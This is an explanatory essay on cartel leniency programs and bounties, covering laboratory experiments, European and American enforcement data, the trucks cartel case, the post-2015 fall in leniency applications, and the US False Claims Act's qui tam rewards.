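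The risk of detection mattered less once leniency was in place. Raising it from zero to 2% cut offers to talk by 16 percentage points under fines alone but by only 3 under leniency, a drop that could be due to chance. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that large fines may complement leniency better than more investigators would. That may go slightly too far, because adding the 2% risk of detection under leniency cut the rate at which pairs formed cartels from 9.1% to 4%, a statistically significant drop.

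The follow-up also supports the idea that a low fine without leniency can help cartels. Victims of undercutting reported the cartel 20% of the time when the fine was 200, but only 3% when it was 1,000 with a 2% chance of detection. When the researchers kept the low fine but removed the option to report, offers to talk fell from 59% to 32%. Students were evidently more willing to collude when they could punish a cheat cheaply by reporting.

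### Where other experiments disagree

The bounty did much worse in an earlier experiment, *Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007). Groups of three sold identical products in a single round after talking freely for up to ten minutes. Under the bounty, a participant who reported the cartel could earn a share of the others' fines. Leniency reduced the number of cartels, but more cartels formed with the bounty than under fines alone.

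Bigoni and colleagues think most of those cartels were traps. The students in their own experiment also set traps, but had at least 20 periods to learn that an offer to collude usually ended in a report, while participants in the other experiment had only one round. On this reading, people first reacted to a bounty the same way in both experiments, and the results differ because only one experiment lasted long enough for distrust to spread. The number of cartels would then be a poor measure of a bounty's success, since a cartel that exists for a few seconds so that one member can betray the other does customers little harm.

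Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, used a similar market but kept the same three people together for at least 20 rounds. Each member of their 52 groups in Amsterdam chose a price from 101 to 110, and the lowest price won all the sales. A cartel formed only if all three agreed to talk, and they then had up to a minute to exchange price ranges and nothing else. The authority had a 15% chance of detecting a cartel and fined each member 10% of revenue. Under leniency, the first to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full.

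Groups had a cartel in 47% of rounds when talking was legal, 27% when it could lead to a fine and 13% when leniency was also available. Prices were above the minimum in 60%, 50% and 16% of rounds, respectively. Leniency therefore lowered prices in the Amsterdam experiment, though it had not done so in Stockholm and Rome.

However, leniency did not reduce repeat offending in Amsterdam. Bigoni and colleagues suggest this was because members could report only after they had seen the market price. Nobody could undercut the others and report them at the same time, so a report was less of a betrayal and did less damage to trust. This explanation fits their own finding that pairs rarely colluded again after a secret report.

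The Amsterdam results also show that how experimenters define a cartel can affect what they find. Individual students were about as willing to talk under leniency as under fines alone, yet fewer cartels formed under leniency. This was partly because groups of three more often had a single student who refused, and one refusal blocked the conversation. Under such a rule, a modest change in willingness can greatly change the number of cartels.

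### When conspirators can talk freely

Real conspirators talk freely instead of bargaining by typing numbers into a box. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek let pairs of students chat freely before each round if both agreed to talk, and leniency had little effect. Some pairs agreed that if the authority caught them, they would keep charging the same prices without talking again.

Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021), in *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, removed the vote on whether to talk. They formed 50 markets in Potsdam and Berlin, each with three students as firms and a fourth as the competition authority. A chat window opened automatically for a minute before every round except the first. Talking was legal, and only an agreement on prices counted as a cartel.

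When a firm reported, or a random check occurred (a 10% chance), the student playing the authority read the chat and the prices. That student then decided how long any cartel had lasted and whether each firm should lose none, half or all of its cartel profits. To encourage careful judgment, the researchers paid these students for agreeing with a competition lawyer who read the same transcripts after the session. The students agreed with the lawyer 76% of the time on whether a firm had taken part in a cartel.

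The lawyer counted active cartels in 43% of rounds under fines alone and 39% under leniency. When Andres and colleagues weighted each cartel by its severity, the figures were 32% and 34%. Prices averaged 6.7 under fines alone and 6.6 under leniency. Members reported 4 of 32 cartels under fines alone and 10 of 44 under leniency. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Prices were also far higher than in Stockholm and Rome, although the range of prices was the same and three firms should find it harder to collude than two. Even in rounds where the lawyer saw no cartel, prices averaged 5.7, nearly double the competitive price of 3. Andres and colleagues argue that harmless conversation builds trust, which weakens leniency because it relies on suspicion. They also think earlier experiments exaggerated the effect of leniency, because forming a cartel by clicking a button is easy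 and attracts people with little commitment, who are the most likely to report.

This does not prove that leniency fails. Andres and colleagues changed several features at once, so they can't tell which one made the difference. Their sample was large enough to detect a big effect reliably, but had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium one. In their pretests, which used a similar market, cartels were active in 87% of rounds under fines alone and 26% under leniency.

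| Experiment | Firms per market | Conversation | Rounds together | Did leniency reduce cartels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apesteguia and colleagues | 3 | Free, ten minutes | One | Yes |
| Hinloopen and Soetevent | 3 | Prices only | 20 or more | Yes |
| Bigoni and colleagues | 2 | Prices only | About seven on average | Yes |
| Dijkstra and colleagues | 2 | Free | Many | Hardly |
| Andres and colleagues | 3 | Free, one minute a round | 25 or more | No |

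Leniency failed where people could both talk freely and go on dealing with one another. Neither condition seems to be enough on its own, since leniency worked in the single-round game with the longest chat and among the Amsterdam groups that stayed together throughout. The five experiments differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that the combination is what makes leniency fail, but it makes sense, because a friendly promise is worth more when the person who made it will be back next round.

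Andres and colleagues did not test a bounty, so their results leave open whether money would have broken the trust that immunity did not.

### Ringleaders and places in the queue

Excluding ringleaders from immunity could either reduce or increase collusion. It may discourage people from starting a cartel, because whoever starts one gives up the chance of immunity. But it also makes the ringleader a safer partner, since everyone knows that a ringleader who confesses will pay the full fine.

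Suppose the two-firm cartel in the worked example faces fines with leniency, the ringleader is excluded from leniency, and the other firm reports the cartel if betrayed. In a new calculation with the same assumptions, the highest chance of betrayal at which staying loyal is still profitable rises from 45% to about 57% for the ordinary member and 73% for the ringleader. Excluding the ringleader should therefore make this cartel easier to sustain.

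In an experiment with 32 students in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues tested a rule that excludes ringleaders from leniency. The rule did not change how often cartels formed, but prices rose. The researchers treat this result as very preliminary because a cartel of two is the worst case for the rule. Once the ringleader is excluded, only one member can claim leniency, so there is no race to report. In a cartel of five, four members could still race, so the rule might do much less harm.

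A related design choice is whether later reporters should get anything. Landeo and Spier (2018) studied groups that commit short-lived offenses such as insider trading or market manipulation. According to Andres and colleagues, the study showed in theory and in an experiment that detection and deterrence improve when the size of the benefit depends on a person's place in the reporting queue. This supports rewarding speed, but it does not show whether the American or European rule for latecomers is better, because both base the benefit on the order of reporting.

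Buckenmaier, Dimant and Mittone also tested leniency in a laboratory experiment that combined bribery with tax payments. When leniency was available, participants colluded less, accepted fewer bribes and paid more tax. The researchers found no sign that it encouraged people to offer bribes. The improvement continued after they withdrew the scheme, which suggests that leniency can have a lasting effect on what people expect of one another.

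### How far students can stand in for conspirators

Real price-fixers can face prison, the loss of their careers and lawsuits from customers, while a student in the laboratory loses only a €1 fine. The harsher consequences could make people more afraid of betrayal than the students were, but could also make them slower to confess, since immunity from a fine leaves many of the other consequences in place. The experiments can't show which effect is larger. They also can't show much about how a company decides whether to confess, because one person decides for each firm in these games, while in a real company the board, its lawyers and the managers who fixed the prices may all want different things.

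The size of an effect in such a game is therefore a poor guide to its size in a real industry. The comparisons between laws are more informative, because students in the same laboratory faced the same market and stakes whichever law applied. Bigoni and colleagues expect the deterrent effects they found for leniency and bounties to carry over to real cartels, but doubt that many firms would bring a fine on themselves out of spite, especially when a conviction can also disqualify them from future work.

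The fines in the experiments by Bigoni and colleagues were also artificial, because they stayed the same however long a cartel had lasted. In most countries, fines grow with the cartel's duration and profits. Under such fines, a member of an old cartel would have more to fear from a partner's confession than a member of a new one, and these experiments could not measure this difference.

Time is probably the largest difference. A pair in Stockholm or Rome could expect to stay together for fewer than seven periods, and the bounty was worth two and a half periods of the extra profit from perfect collusion. The students who reported almost every cartel therefore had little future profit to lose, and the worked example suggests that such partnerships are the easiest for a bounty to break.

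## What happened to cartels after leniency was introduced

Nobody knows how many cartels exist. Researchers see only those that authorities catch, which most published estimates put at between 10% and 33% of the total, according to Competition Policy International. A rise in confessions after a new leniency program therefore doesn't show by itself that the program is working. Economists have tried to infer whether it is from changes in the number of detected cartels over time and from how long those cartels had lasted.

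### Inferring hidden cartels from detected ones

Suppose an economy has 100 cartels, and each year the authority uncovers 10% of them and ten new ones form. A leniency program then doubles the detection rate to 20%. The authority finds 20 cartels in the first year, but only ten new ones form, so the total starts to shrink and eventually settles at about 50. The authority then finds 20% of 50, or ten a year, the same number as before the program, even though there are half as many cartels. If the program also deters people, so that only six cartels form each year, discoveries will settle at six a year.

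A jump in discoveries suggests better detection, and a later fall below the old level suggests deterrence. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) used this reasoning to test the effect of the 1993 reform, using every criminal cartel case the US Department of Justice filed between 1985 and 2005. Discoveries rose immediately after the reform and then dropped quickly. Miller concluded that this was consistent with both better detection and more deterrence. Lapenta notes that the initial rise remained after Miller allowed for the business cycle, the Antitrust Division's budget and the size of its fines.

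A fall in cartel discoveries after leniency may reflect deterrence, but discoveries also fall when an authority gets worse at finding cartels. *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) shows that a change in the detection rate can move the number of discovered cartels in either direction. Better detection produces more cases if the authority was catching very few cartels, but fewer if it was already catching nearly all of them, because deterrence then outweighs the higher rate of discovery. The number of cases alone therefore doesn't show whether detection has improved or worsened.

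One proposed way to judge whether leniency works is to track how long detected cartels had lasted. Cartels differ in how strongly their members are tempted to cheat. When detection improves, the least stable cartels, which also tend to be the short-lived ones, collapse at once. The authority then draws its cases from the more stable cartels that remain, so the average age of detected cartels rises. It later falls because even stable cartels now break up sooner than they used to.

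Only the first half of that prediction clearly applies to leniency. When Harrington and Chang added a leniency program to their model and ran it with a range of values, the duration of detected cartels always rose in the short run, but in the long run it could rise or fall. The logic could also fail altogether in some industries. For example, if the least profitable cartels are in the calmest markets, the first to collapse may be the long-lived ones. Harrington and Chang think such cases are uncommon.

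### What the American and European records show

The European Union's first leniency program, adopted in 1996, seems to have done little. Brenner (2009) studied European cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no increase in the number or duration of detected cartels, according to the summary in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024). Brenner also found that fines rose and investigations became about a year and a half shorter, so the program may have helped the Commission prove its cases without helping it detect cartels. This fits the program's design, which left firms unsure how much their fines would be reduced.

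The 2002 reform removed most of that uncertainty for the first firm to report. *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) examined 126 cartels that the Commission detected between the end of 1985 and 2011. Brenner had treated the program's first three years as the short run. Zhou instead sorted cartels by when they started, using those that already existed when the new rules took effect to measure the short-run effect and those that formed afterward to measure the long-run effect. Detected cartels lasted longer at first, as Harrington and Chang's model predicts for an effective policy, and the increase was large and statistically significant.

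The long-run part of the result is much less certain. Only five of the European cartels had formed after the 2002 reform, too few to support an estimate, so Zhou drew on American data, which had 40 cartels that formed after the 1993 reform. This is evidence about the American program, but it applies to the European one only if the two programs work alike, and they differ in how they treat ringleaders and plea bargains.

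Borrell and colleagues had more data and a better comparison. They collected every cartel decision by the European Commission from 1969 to 2018 and by the Spanish competition authority from 1995 to 2018, leaving 227 cases after they excluded those against trade associations alone. Spain adopted leniency in 2008, twelve years after the Commission, so Spanish cartels could serve as a comparison group for the years when only the larger, cross-border cartels had access to it. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps remove the effects of changes that affected both groups at the same time, such as a recession.

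By one estimate, the duration of detected cartels rose by about 98% in the short run after leniency was introduced and fell by 57% in the long run. Researchers have found similar patterns in South Korea, though one study there found only a small and mixed long-run effect.

These effects are large, but part of them could come from how the cases are sorted. The short-run group consists of cartels that were active on the day the program began. If half of all cartels last two years and half last ten, the average lifetime is six years. But on any given day, five out of six active cartels will be ten-year cartels, because those are around for longer, and the average lifetime of the active ones will be 8.7 years. A group chosen this way would look long-lived even if leniency had no effect. The long-run group has the opposite problem, since a cartel that formed after 2008 and was in the data by 2018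 cannot have lasted more than about ten years. Comparing Spain with the rest of Europe does not obviously fix either problem. Zhou divides cartels in the same way, so those estimates may have the same problems.

On a simple average, detected European cartels had lasted 7.7 years in cases without leniency and 7.8 years in cases with it. In Spain, the average rose from 7.5 to 11.2 years. The European averages could be so close because a short-run rise and a long-run fall cancelled out, or because leniency had no effect. Borrell and colleagues also say they can't rule out that leniency makes the toughest undetected cartels more stable.

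The evidence on fines is firmer, though the higher fines are harder to attribute to leniency. *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization* (Chang and Harrington, 2009) reports that the European Commission granted some leniency in 45 of the 50 cartel cases it decided between 1998 and 2007, which cut the average fine per cartel by almost 40%, from €199 million to €123 million. Borrell and colleagues nevertheless found that European cartels paid more in leniency cases even after discounts, an average of €265 million compared with €74 million in other cases, in 2010 prices. The discounts may therefore not have weakened deterrence as one would expect. Confessions may have given the Commission evidence of longer and wider collusion. The Commission may also have raised its fines to offset the discounts, in which case a tougher fining policy explains part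 of the difference.

### Profits, mergers and perceptions

Another approach is to examine ordinary companies' accounts rather than detected cartels. If leniency breaks up collusion, firms should find it harder to charge high prices, and their profit margins should shrink. The effect on margins is worth checking because in the Stockholm and Rome experiments, leniency removed most cartels without lowering the average price.

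*The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019) compares firms affected by a new leniency law with firms not yet affected, across 63 countries that adopted such laws at different times between 1990 and 2012. Gross margins fell after the laws came in, as one would expect if some firms had stopped colluding. This measure reflects deterrence better than a count of convictions because it includes firms that no authority ever investigated. The evidence is still indirect, since governments that adopt leniency may be strengthening other competition rules at the same time.

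Mergers also became more common. Two firms that can no longer fix prices in secret can sometimes get a similar result legally by merging. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, reports that Marx and Zhou found this increase among former cartel members. They treated it as evidence that leniency works, because firms would have less reason to merge if colluding were still easy. The mergers are less welcome for customers, since a merged firm may keep prices high and has no partner left to report it.

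Leniency also seems to change what business people believe about the authorities. An abstract posted by Sokol describes a study of up to 59 countries over 14 years, which found that leniency programs raised the business community's rating of antitrust policy by 10% to 21%. Deterrence depends on such beliefs, though a manager can think an authority is effective and still expect to escape punishment.

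| Study | Evidence | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | US cases, 1985–2005 | Discoveries jumped, then dropped | Weaker detection can also reduce discoveries |
| Brenner | EU cases, 1990–2003 | No clear change in detection or duration | Ends soon after the 2002 reform |
| Zhou (2011) | 126 EU cartels, plus US cases | Detected cartels lasted longer at first, then less long | Only five EU cartels formed after the reform |
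| Borrell and colleagues | 227 EU and Spanish cases, to 2018 | Duration up 98%, then down 57% | Sorting by date may exaggerate both changes |
| Dong and colleagues | Firms in 63 countries, 1990–2012 | Margins fell and mergers rose | Other policies may have changed too |

Together, these studies make it likely that a clear promise of immunity is more effective than a vague one and that it deters some cartels, but none gives a reliable figure for how many it deters. The American and cross-country results are more persuasive because they don't depend on sorting cartels by when they began and ended.

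### The trucks cartel

In January 1997, six months after the European Commission adopted its first leniency program, Europe's main truck makers began to coordinate their prices. They were MAN, Daimler, DAF, Iveco, Scania and Volvo/Renault, which together made about nine out of ten medium and heavy trucks produced in Europe. They discussed list prices, which dealers use to work out what customers pay. They also agreed on when to introduce the cleaner engines required by new emissions rules and how to pass the cost on to buyers. At first, senior managers met, sometimes alongside trade fairs. From 2004, the companies' German subsidiaries took over, often exchanging the information by email.

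The truck makers' cartel survived the leniency reforms of 2002 and 2006. In September 2010, MAN asked the European Commission for immunity. The Commission did not announce the request, and in January 2011 its officials carried out dawn raids, arriving without warning at the other truck makers' offices to search for documents before anyone could destroy them.

After the raids alerted the other companies, they began competing to be the next to cooperate. Volvo/Renault received a 40% reduction for cooperating, Daimler 30% and Iveco 10%, while DAF received none. All four received another 10% reduction, separate from leniency, for admitting their part and accepting a quicker procedure. In July 2016 the Commission imposed fines of €2.93 billion, its largest total for a cartel at the time. Daimler alone paid about €1 billion. MAN paid nothing, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion. Scania refused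 to settle, and the Commission fined it €880 million in 2017.

More than five years passed between the raids and the main decision. That was slow even for the Commission, whose cartel decisions between 1996 and 2014 took an average of 3.8 years by Zhou's calculation. Besides the fines, the truck makers faced lawsuits from buyers in many countries for the extra they had paid. MAN's immunity from the fine gave it no general protection from those claims, just as amnesty had not protected Christie's.

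The case is mixed evidence on whether leniency works. The program did not deter the truck makers, who started colluding when leniency was already available, and none of them applied for it for more than 13 years. But when MAN did apply, the cartel was still running and the Commission had not raided anyone, so it is hard to see what else would have exposed it.

### Cartels that were already dying

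The trucks case may be unusual, and leniency may mostly bring in cartels that were already collapsing or had collapsed. In a model by Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, firms rush to report once the cartel has collapsed, when they no longer have collusive profits to protect. Prosecuting such a cartel doesn't stop any overcharging, because that has already ended, and it takes up staff who might otherwise have shut down an active cartel.

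In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Gärtner and Zhou documented that conspirators often apply for leniency long after their cartel has ended. In data from Borrell and colleagues, members of ten cartels benefited from leniency programs that were introduced after their cartels had broken up.

Firms do not always hurry to apply for leniency. Zhou counted 338 leniency applications in the Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, and 54% of them came after an investigation had opened. Within a cartel, the typical gap between one application and the next was about 16 weeks, and the average was 32. Opening an investigation did not measurably speed up applications in the market under investigation, which fits poorly with the idea that firms race to apply. It did speed up applications in other markets where one of the same companies was also colluding. Of 176 applications from cartels with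 overlapping members, 44% came within six months of a dawn raid on a related cartel.

This knock-on effect is the opposite of what Marshall and colleagues feared in the United States, where prosecutors ask a company they have caught about its other products. The Commission has no such policy, so a European company raided over one product can decide for itself whether to report another. Apparently the raid often makes it worry that a partner will report it first.

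The 2002 reform did, however, lead more firms to apply for leniency before the Commission had begun investigating. This had happened in only 24% of the cartels the Commission detected before the reform, and the share nearly tripled afterwards. Some of those applications will have concerned cartels that had already ended, but the Commission still learned from them about cartels it was not yet investigating.

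Punishing cartels that have already collapsed can also deter new ones, because it raises the fine that firms expect if they join a cartel. Suppose a two-firm cartel has a 10% chance of detection each year and a 20% chance of collapsing by itself. Without leniency, each firm's expected fine is 10% of the full amount per year. With leniency, both firms rush to report if the cartel collapses, and each has an even chance of being first and avoiding the fine. The expected fine is then 0.8 × 10% from ordinary detection plus 0.2 × 50% from the race to report, or 18% of the full amount. (This calculation is new but uses the structure of Harrington and Chang's model.) The expected fine almost doubles, although all the extra cases involve cartels that had already collapsed.

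With the same numbers, the objection could still be right. If leniency cases kept the staff so busy that ordinary detection dropped from 10% to 1%, the expected fine would be just under 11%, barely higher than before the program, so deterrence would be much the same. But the cartels that formed would last longer, because the authority would stop active cartels only a tenth as often.

Harrington and Chang think some real authorities could be in this position. They cite an account that the Commission's cartel unit had about 60 staff for 50 cartels in the mid-2000s, and a former chief economist's impression that leniency cases were as long and involved as any other. Fines can also be too low to deter much. Chile's maximum was about $25 million per company when it was pursuing a suspected cartel in a chicken market with annual sales of around $1 billion. Spagnolo and Marvão complain in *Cartels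 and Leniency* that an authority can use generous leniency to collect convictions at the expense of deterrence.

The objection seems right about many individual cases but wrong about leniency in general. Leniency does bring in many cartels that have already collapsed or are close to collapsing. Whether that matters depends on whether the authority keeps looking for cartels that are still operating.

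### Why applications fell after 2015

According to Lapenta's figures, leniency applications fell 65% between 2015 and 2021 across 51 jurisdictions with complete records. The drop was 58% in OECD countries and 60% in Europe. Of the jurisdictions that received any applications, 82% had fewer in 2021 than in 2015. The average had already fallen 42% by 2019, so the pandemic did not start the decline, though it may have worsened it.

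Applications then picked up in Brazil, Italy and the EU. In 2023 Lapenta thought it was too early to call this a reversal. The OECD counted 383 applications for 2023, which suggests that the recovery was more than a brief rise.

The totals include every firm that applied in a case, not just the first to report. The 58% fall in applications could therefore partly reflect fewer later applicants or smaller cartels, and the number of cartels exposed may have fallen by less. Lapenta considers many possible causes and doubts that any one of them explains the fall by itself.

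Many lawyers first blame damages suits for the fall in leniency applications. A firm with immunity may be the easiest target for customers' claims, because it has little reason to appeal the authority's decision, which then becomes final against it while the other cartel members are still in court. An EU directive made such suits easier in 2014, which fits the timing of the fall. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, which Lapenta describes, cartels became more stable when customers could sue. Applications also fell, but the fall was not statistically significant.

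But the decline in leniency applications matches the introduction of damages suits less closely than it first appears. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently introduced damages suits and were among the most active users of leniency. Applications fell afterwards in most of them, but in some the decline had begun earlier, and in others applications later rose again. The United States had a similar decline without any recent change to its damages rules. The recovery is also hard to explain if damages suits were the main cause, since the right to sue remains. Damages suits probably discourage some European firms from confessing, but they can't explain a worldwide fall.

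Legislators have tried to reduce the conflict between leniency and damages claims. In the US, a successful leniency applicant has since 2004 been liable only for the actual harm it caused, while other cartel members owe triple damages. In the EU, a firm with immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers, and pays other victims only if the rest of the cartel can't. Buccirossi, Marvão and Spagnolo propose freeing the immune firm from damages altogether and leaving the other members to pay, but those members might not have enough money to compensate everyone.

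**Prosecution of individuals.** The threat of prison could push managers to confess or give them a stronger reason to keep one another quiet, and the evidence is mixed. Leniency applications in the United States surged after the 1993 reform, which protected a confessing company's staff as well as the company. In Australia, applications fell in the four years after the country introduced jail terms for cartel offences in 2009, and British lawyers have reported that the criminal offence may put firms off applying. One possible reason is that immunity often covers only the employees of the first firm to confess, so staff at the second or third firm risk incriminating themselves. But jail terms may not explain the general decline in applications, which began six years after Australia's change, because most of the countries in the OECD's figures did not start jailing price-fixers in 2015.

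A leniency applicant has to find old documents, interview staff who may have left, and often do this again for several authorities. Cartels now more often span many countries, and authorities cooperate more than they did in 2012, so one confession can set off proceedings by authorities the firm never intended to contact. In a survey from the winter of 2019–2020, 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators named the administrative burden and the demands of cooperation as the main reason for the decline in applications. These burdens deter some firms, but most respondents in both groups thought something else mattered more.

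Companies may have learned to collude in ways that are harder to confess to. If they pass information through a shared supplier or let algorithms set prices, even a willing applicant may struggle to prove there was an agreement. This is plausible, and it would explain why leniency seems to work best some years after it begins and then become less effective. However, nobody has measured how common these methods are among undetected cartels. Firms were also hiding evidence long before 2015, as the organic peroxides cartel did with its pink and red paper.

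Leniency applications may have fallen because there were fewer cartels, and Miller's American results give this explanation some support. Applications also fell by more than cartel decisions did, which could mean that authorities were still effective but had fewer cartels left to find, although decisions would lag anyway because they come years after applications. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2021 that believing cartels were nearly gone would take "a very hopeful view of human nature" (quoted in Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*). Applications have since recovered, which also counts against this explanation unless many new cartels have formed.

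If leniency cases crowd out an authority's own searches, firms have less reason to confess because they are less likely to be caught otherwise. In the European data of Borrell and colleagues, the Commission opened 72% of cases on its own initiative before the leniency program and 21% under it. Under the program, 72% of cases began with a leniency application.

The percentages make the change look larger than it was. The Commission opened about 28 cases on its own initiative in the earlier group and about 22 in the later one, so much of the shift comes from the addition of leniency cases. More recent figures show even heavier reliance on leniency. Ysewyn and Kahmann, whose review Lapenta cites, found that all but two of the investigations behind the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 had started with a firm seeking immunity. A company looking at that record could reasonably have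 concluded that the Commission would never find its cartel unless another member reported it.

The explanation that best fits the theory is that authorities neglected independent detection, and this probably accounts for part of the decline in Europe. It does not explain the decline everywhere. In Spain, only 42% of cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 came directly from leniency applications. In Latin America and the Caribbean, applications fell by 66%, but only three of the 13 jurisdictions with a program had been getting at least one a year, so those authorities can hardly have come to depend on them.

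It is also the cause that authorities can influence most. They can search bidding data for suspicious patterns, make it easier for customers to complain, and, as the United States now does, pay individuals who report a cartel. Each of these can uncover cartels that no member would have confessed to. They also give members a new reason to confess, because even a firm that trusts all its partners has to worry that a purchasing manager will notice suspicious prices.

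## The False Claims Act: paying insiders to sue over fraud on the government

Immunity gives a purchasing manager who never joined the cartel no reason to report it, but a financial reward might. The False Claims Act offers such rewards for exposing fraud on the US government, and relators, the private parties who sue on the government's behalf, have filed thousands of suits since 1986.

### From a sealed complaint to a payment

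A relator needs a lawyer because courts do not let relators represent themselves. Together they file a complaint in federal court under seal, which keeps it secret even from the defendant. They also give the government a copy with their evidence. The government then has 60 days to investigate and can ask the court for more time, as Judge Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*.

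Next the government decides whether to join the suit. If it joins, its lawyers take the lead. If it declines, the relator may continue alone, though the government can still join later for good cause. The case is civil, so the relator only has to show that the fraud more likely than not happened. A defendant that loses owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for every false claim. Few cases reach trial, because defendants tend to settle the clear ones and relators often drop the weak ones.

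The relator receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the government joins the suit and 25 to 30% if it does not. If the suit rests mainly on public reports, the relator receives at most 10%.

A case against Kyphon, a medical device company, shows what these rules can be worth. Leder-Luis (2023) describes it in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, a study of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and the disabled. Kyphon sold a kit for repairing cracked vertebrae by injecting bone cement through the skin. Doctors can safely do this without keeping the patient overnight, but in December 2005 whistleblowers alleged that Kyphon was urging hospitals to admit these patients. Medicare paid $6,000 to $11,000 for a short hospital stay and $500 to $2,000 for outpatient treatment, so hospitals that admitted patients could afford to pay more for the kit.

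If a hospital billed $9,000 when $1,000 was due, Medicare lost $8,000 and could claim triple that, $24,000, plus penalties. Kyphon settled in May 2008 for $75 million without admitting guilt. If the government had joined the suit, the relators' share would be 15% to 25%, or $11.25 million to $18.75 million, before they paid their lawyers. At 20%, they would get $15 million and the government would keep $60 million.

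A percentage bounty also avoids a danger in the worked example, where two conspirators could arrange a report and split a reward as large as the fine. Under the False Claims Act, the defendant pays at least $100 for every $30 the relator receives, so a pair that staged a report would lose most of what the defendant paid.

The first-to-file bar gives the whole share to whoever files first. Relators also cannot join a suit that the government has already started (Congressional Research Service, 2013). Because suits are filed under seal, an insider who is still gathering evidence cannot see whether a colleague has filed. A second relator may be able to sue if a court dismisses the first suit on procedural grounds.

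### What the recoveries count

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion, also a record, and over $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. Health care accounted for about 84% of the total.

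The government has not collected all of this money. The qui tam figure includes a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark, both of which are under appeal. Without them, the qui tam total would be around $3.5 billion. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, published by the TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, puts the year's payments to relators at about $330 million, or 6% of the qui tam total. The share is low largely because relators receive nothing from a judgment while it is under appeal.

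The Janssen case also shows how far a penalty can exceed the loss. A jury found that the company's unlawful promotion of two HIV drugs caused nearly 160,000 false claims. The judge ordered it to pay $360 million in triple damages and $1.28 billion in penalties (Bloomberg Government, *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award*, 2026). The loss was therefore $120 million, and Janssen owes almost 14 times that amount. Because the government declined to join the case, the relators would receive between $410 million and $492 million if the judgment survives.

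Most relators get far less, and many get nothing. Leder-Luis obtained Justice Department records on 5,967 completed qui tam suits, 3,269 of them about health care. Only 35.7% of the health care suits recovered any money. The median settlement was $1.5 million, but a few very large ones raised the mean to $22.7 million. The median payment to relators was $250,000, and the median suit took 964 days.

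Leder-Luis writes a relator's decision to sue as a condition:

πsR > C

Here π is the chance of winning, s the relator's share, R the expected recovery and C the cost of suing, including the damage to the relator's career. With a 35.7% chance of winning, a 20% share and the median settlement, the left-hand side is about $107,000. One survey-based estimate puts the cost of a typical professional malpractice suit at $122,000, so a suit with those odds would hardly be worth filing. With the mean settlement, the left-hand side is $1.6 million. This rough calculation suggests that the Act mainly attracts people with unusually good evidence or knowledge of an unusually large fraud.

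Recoveries, like cartel convictions, are an ambiguous measure of the Act's success, since a record year may only mean that there was more fraud to expose. They also measure only past losses, though the main benefit of a suit may be the fraud it prevents.

### Do bounties bring insiders forward?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tested the effect of the bounty by comparing industries where employees can usually claim it with industries where they usually can't. They identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and a qui tam suit is often possible, compared with 14% in other industries.

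The gap is large and in the direction expected if bounties work. But health care is also more heavily regulated than many industries and employs many licensed professionals, who may be readier to report fraud for reasons unrelated to bounties. The sample also includes only exposed frauds, so it cannot show whether bounties led to more frauds being exposed or mostly changed who exposed them first.

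Dyck and colleagues also found that access to inside information made a given type of person 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud. When they gave larger frauds more weight, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Perhaps outsiders are willing to undertake an expensive investigation when a fraud is large enough. If so, insiders matter most in frauds too small to attract anyone else, where a percentage bounty also pays least.

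### Did the suits change later spending?

Leder-Luis tried to measure deterrence directly in Medicare's payment records. He used 325 Justice Department press releases to assemble 54 groups of cases with similar allegations, then studied the four groups with settlements above $100 million that he could trace in the data. These four account for about 7% of the money from health care qui tam settlements.

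Measuring the suits' effect requires an estimate of what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. Spending on the suspect treatments had often been growing unusually fast, so an average treatment would make a poor comparison. For three of the four groups, Leder-Luis looked for other kinds of spending that had grown similarly, even if in different years. He shifted each one in time to line up with the suspect treatment, then combined them into a weighted average that closely tracked the suspect treatment's spending before the first suit. His estimate of the suits' effect is the difference between the two after that suit. For the fourth group, he compared the accused hospitals with hospitals in other states. He counted only five years of savings, discounted at 10% a year, and subtracted any extra spending on substitute treatments.

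| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated Medicare savings over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflating claims for unusually costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| Unnecessary overnight stays for Kyphon's procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |

The savings total $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements, but 92% of the savings come from the first row. The other three groups together saved $1.46 billion, about one and a half times their settlements of $987 million.

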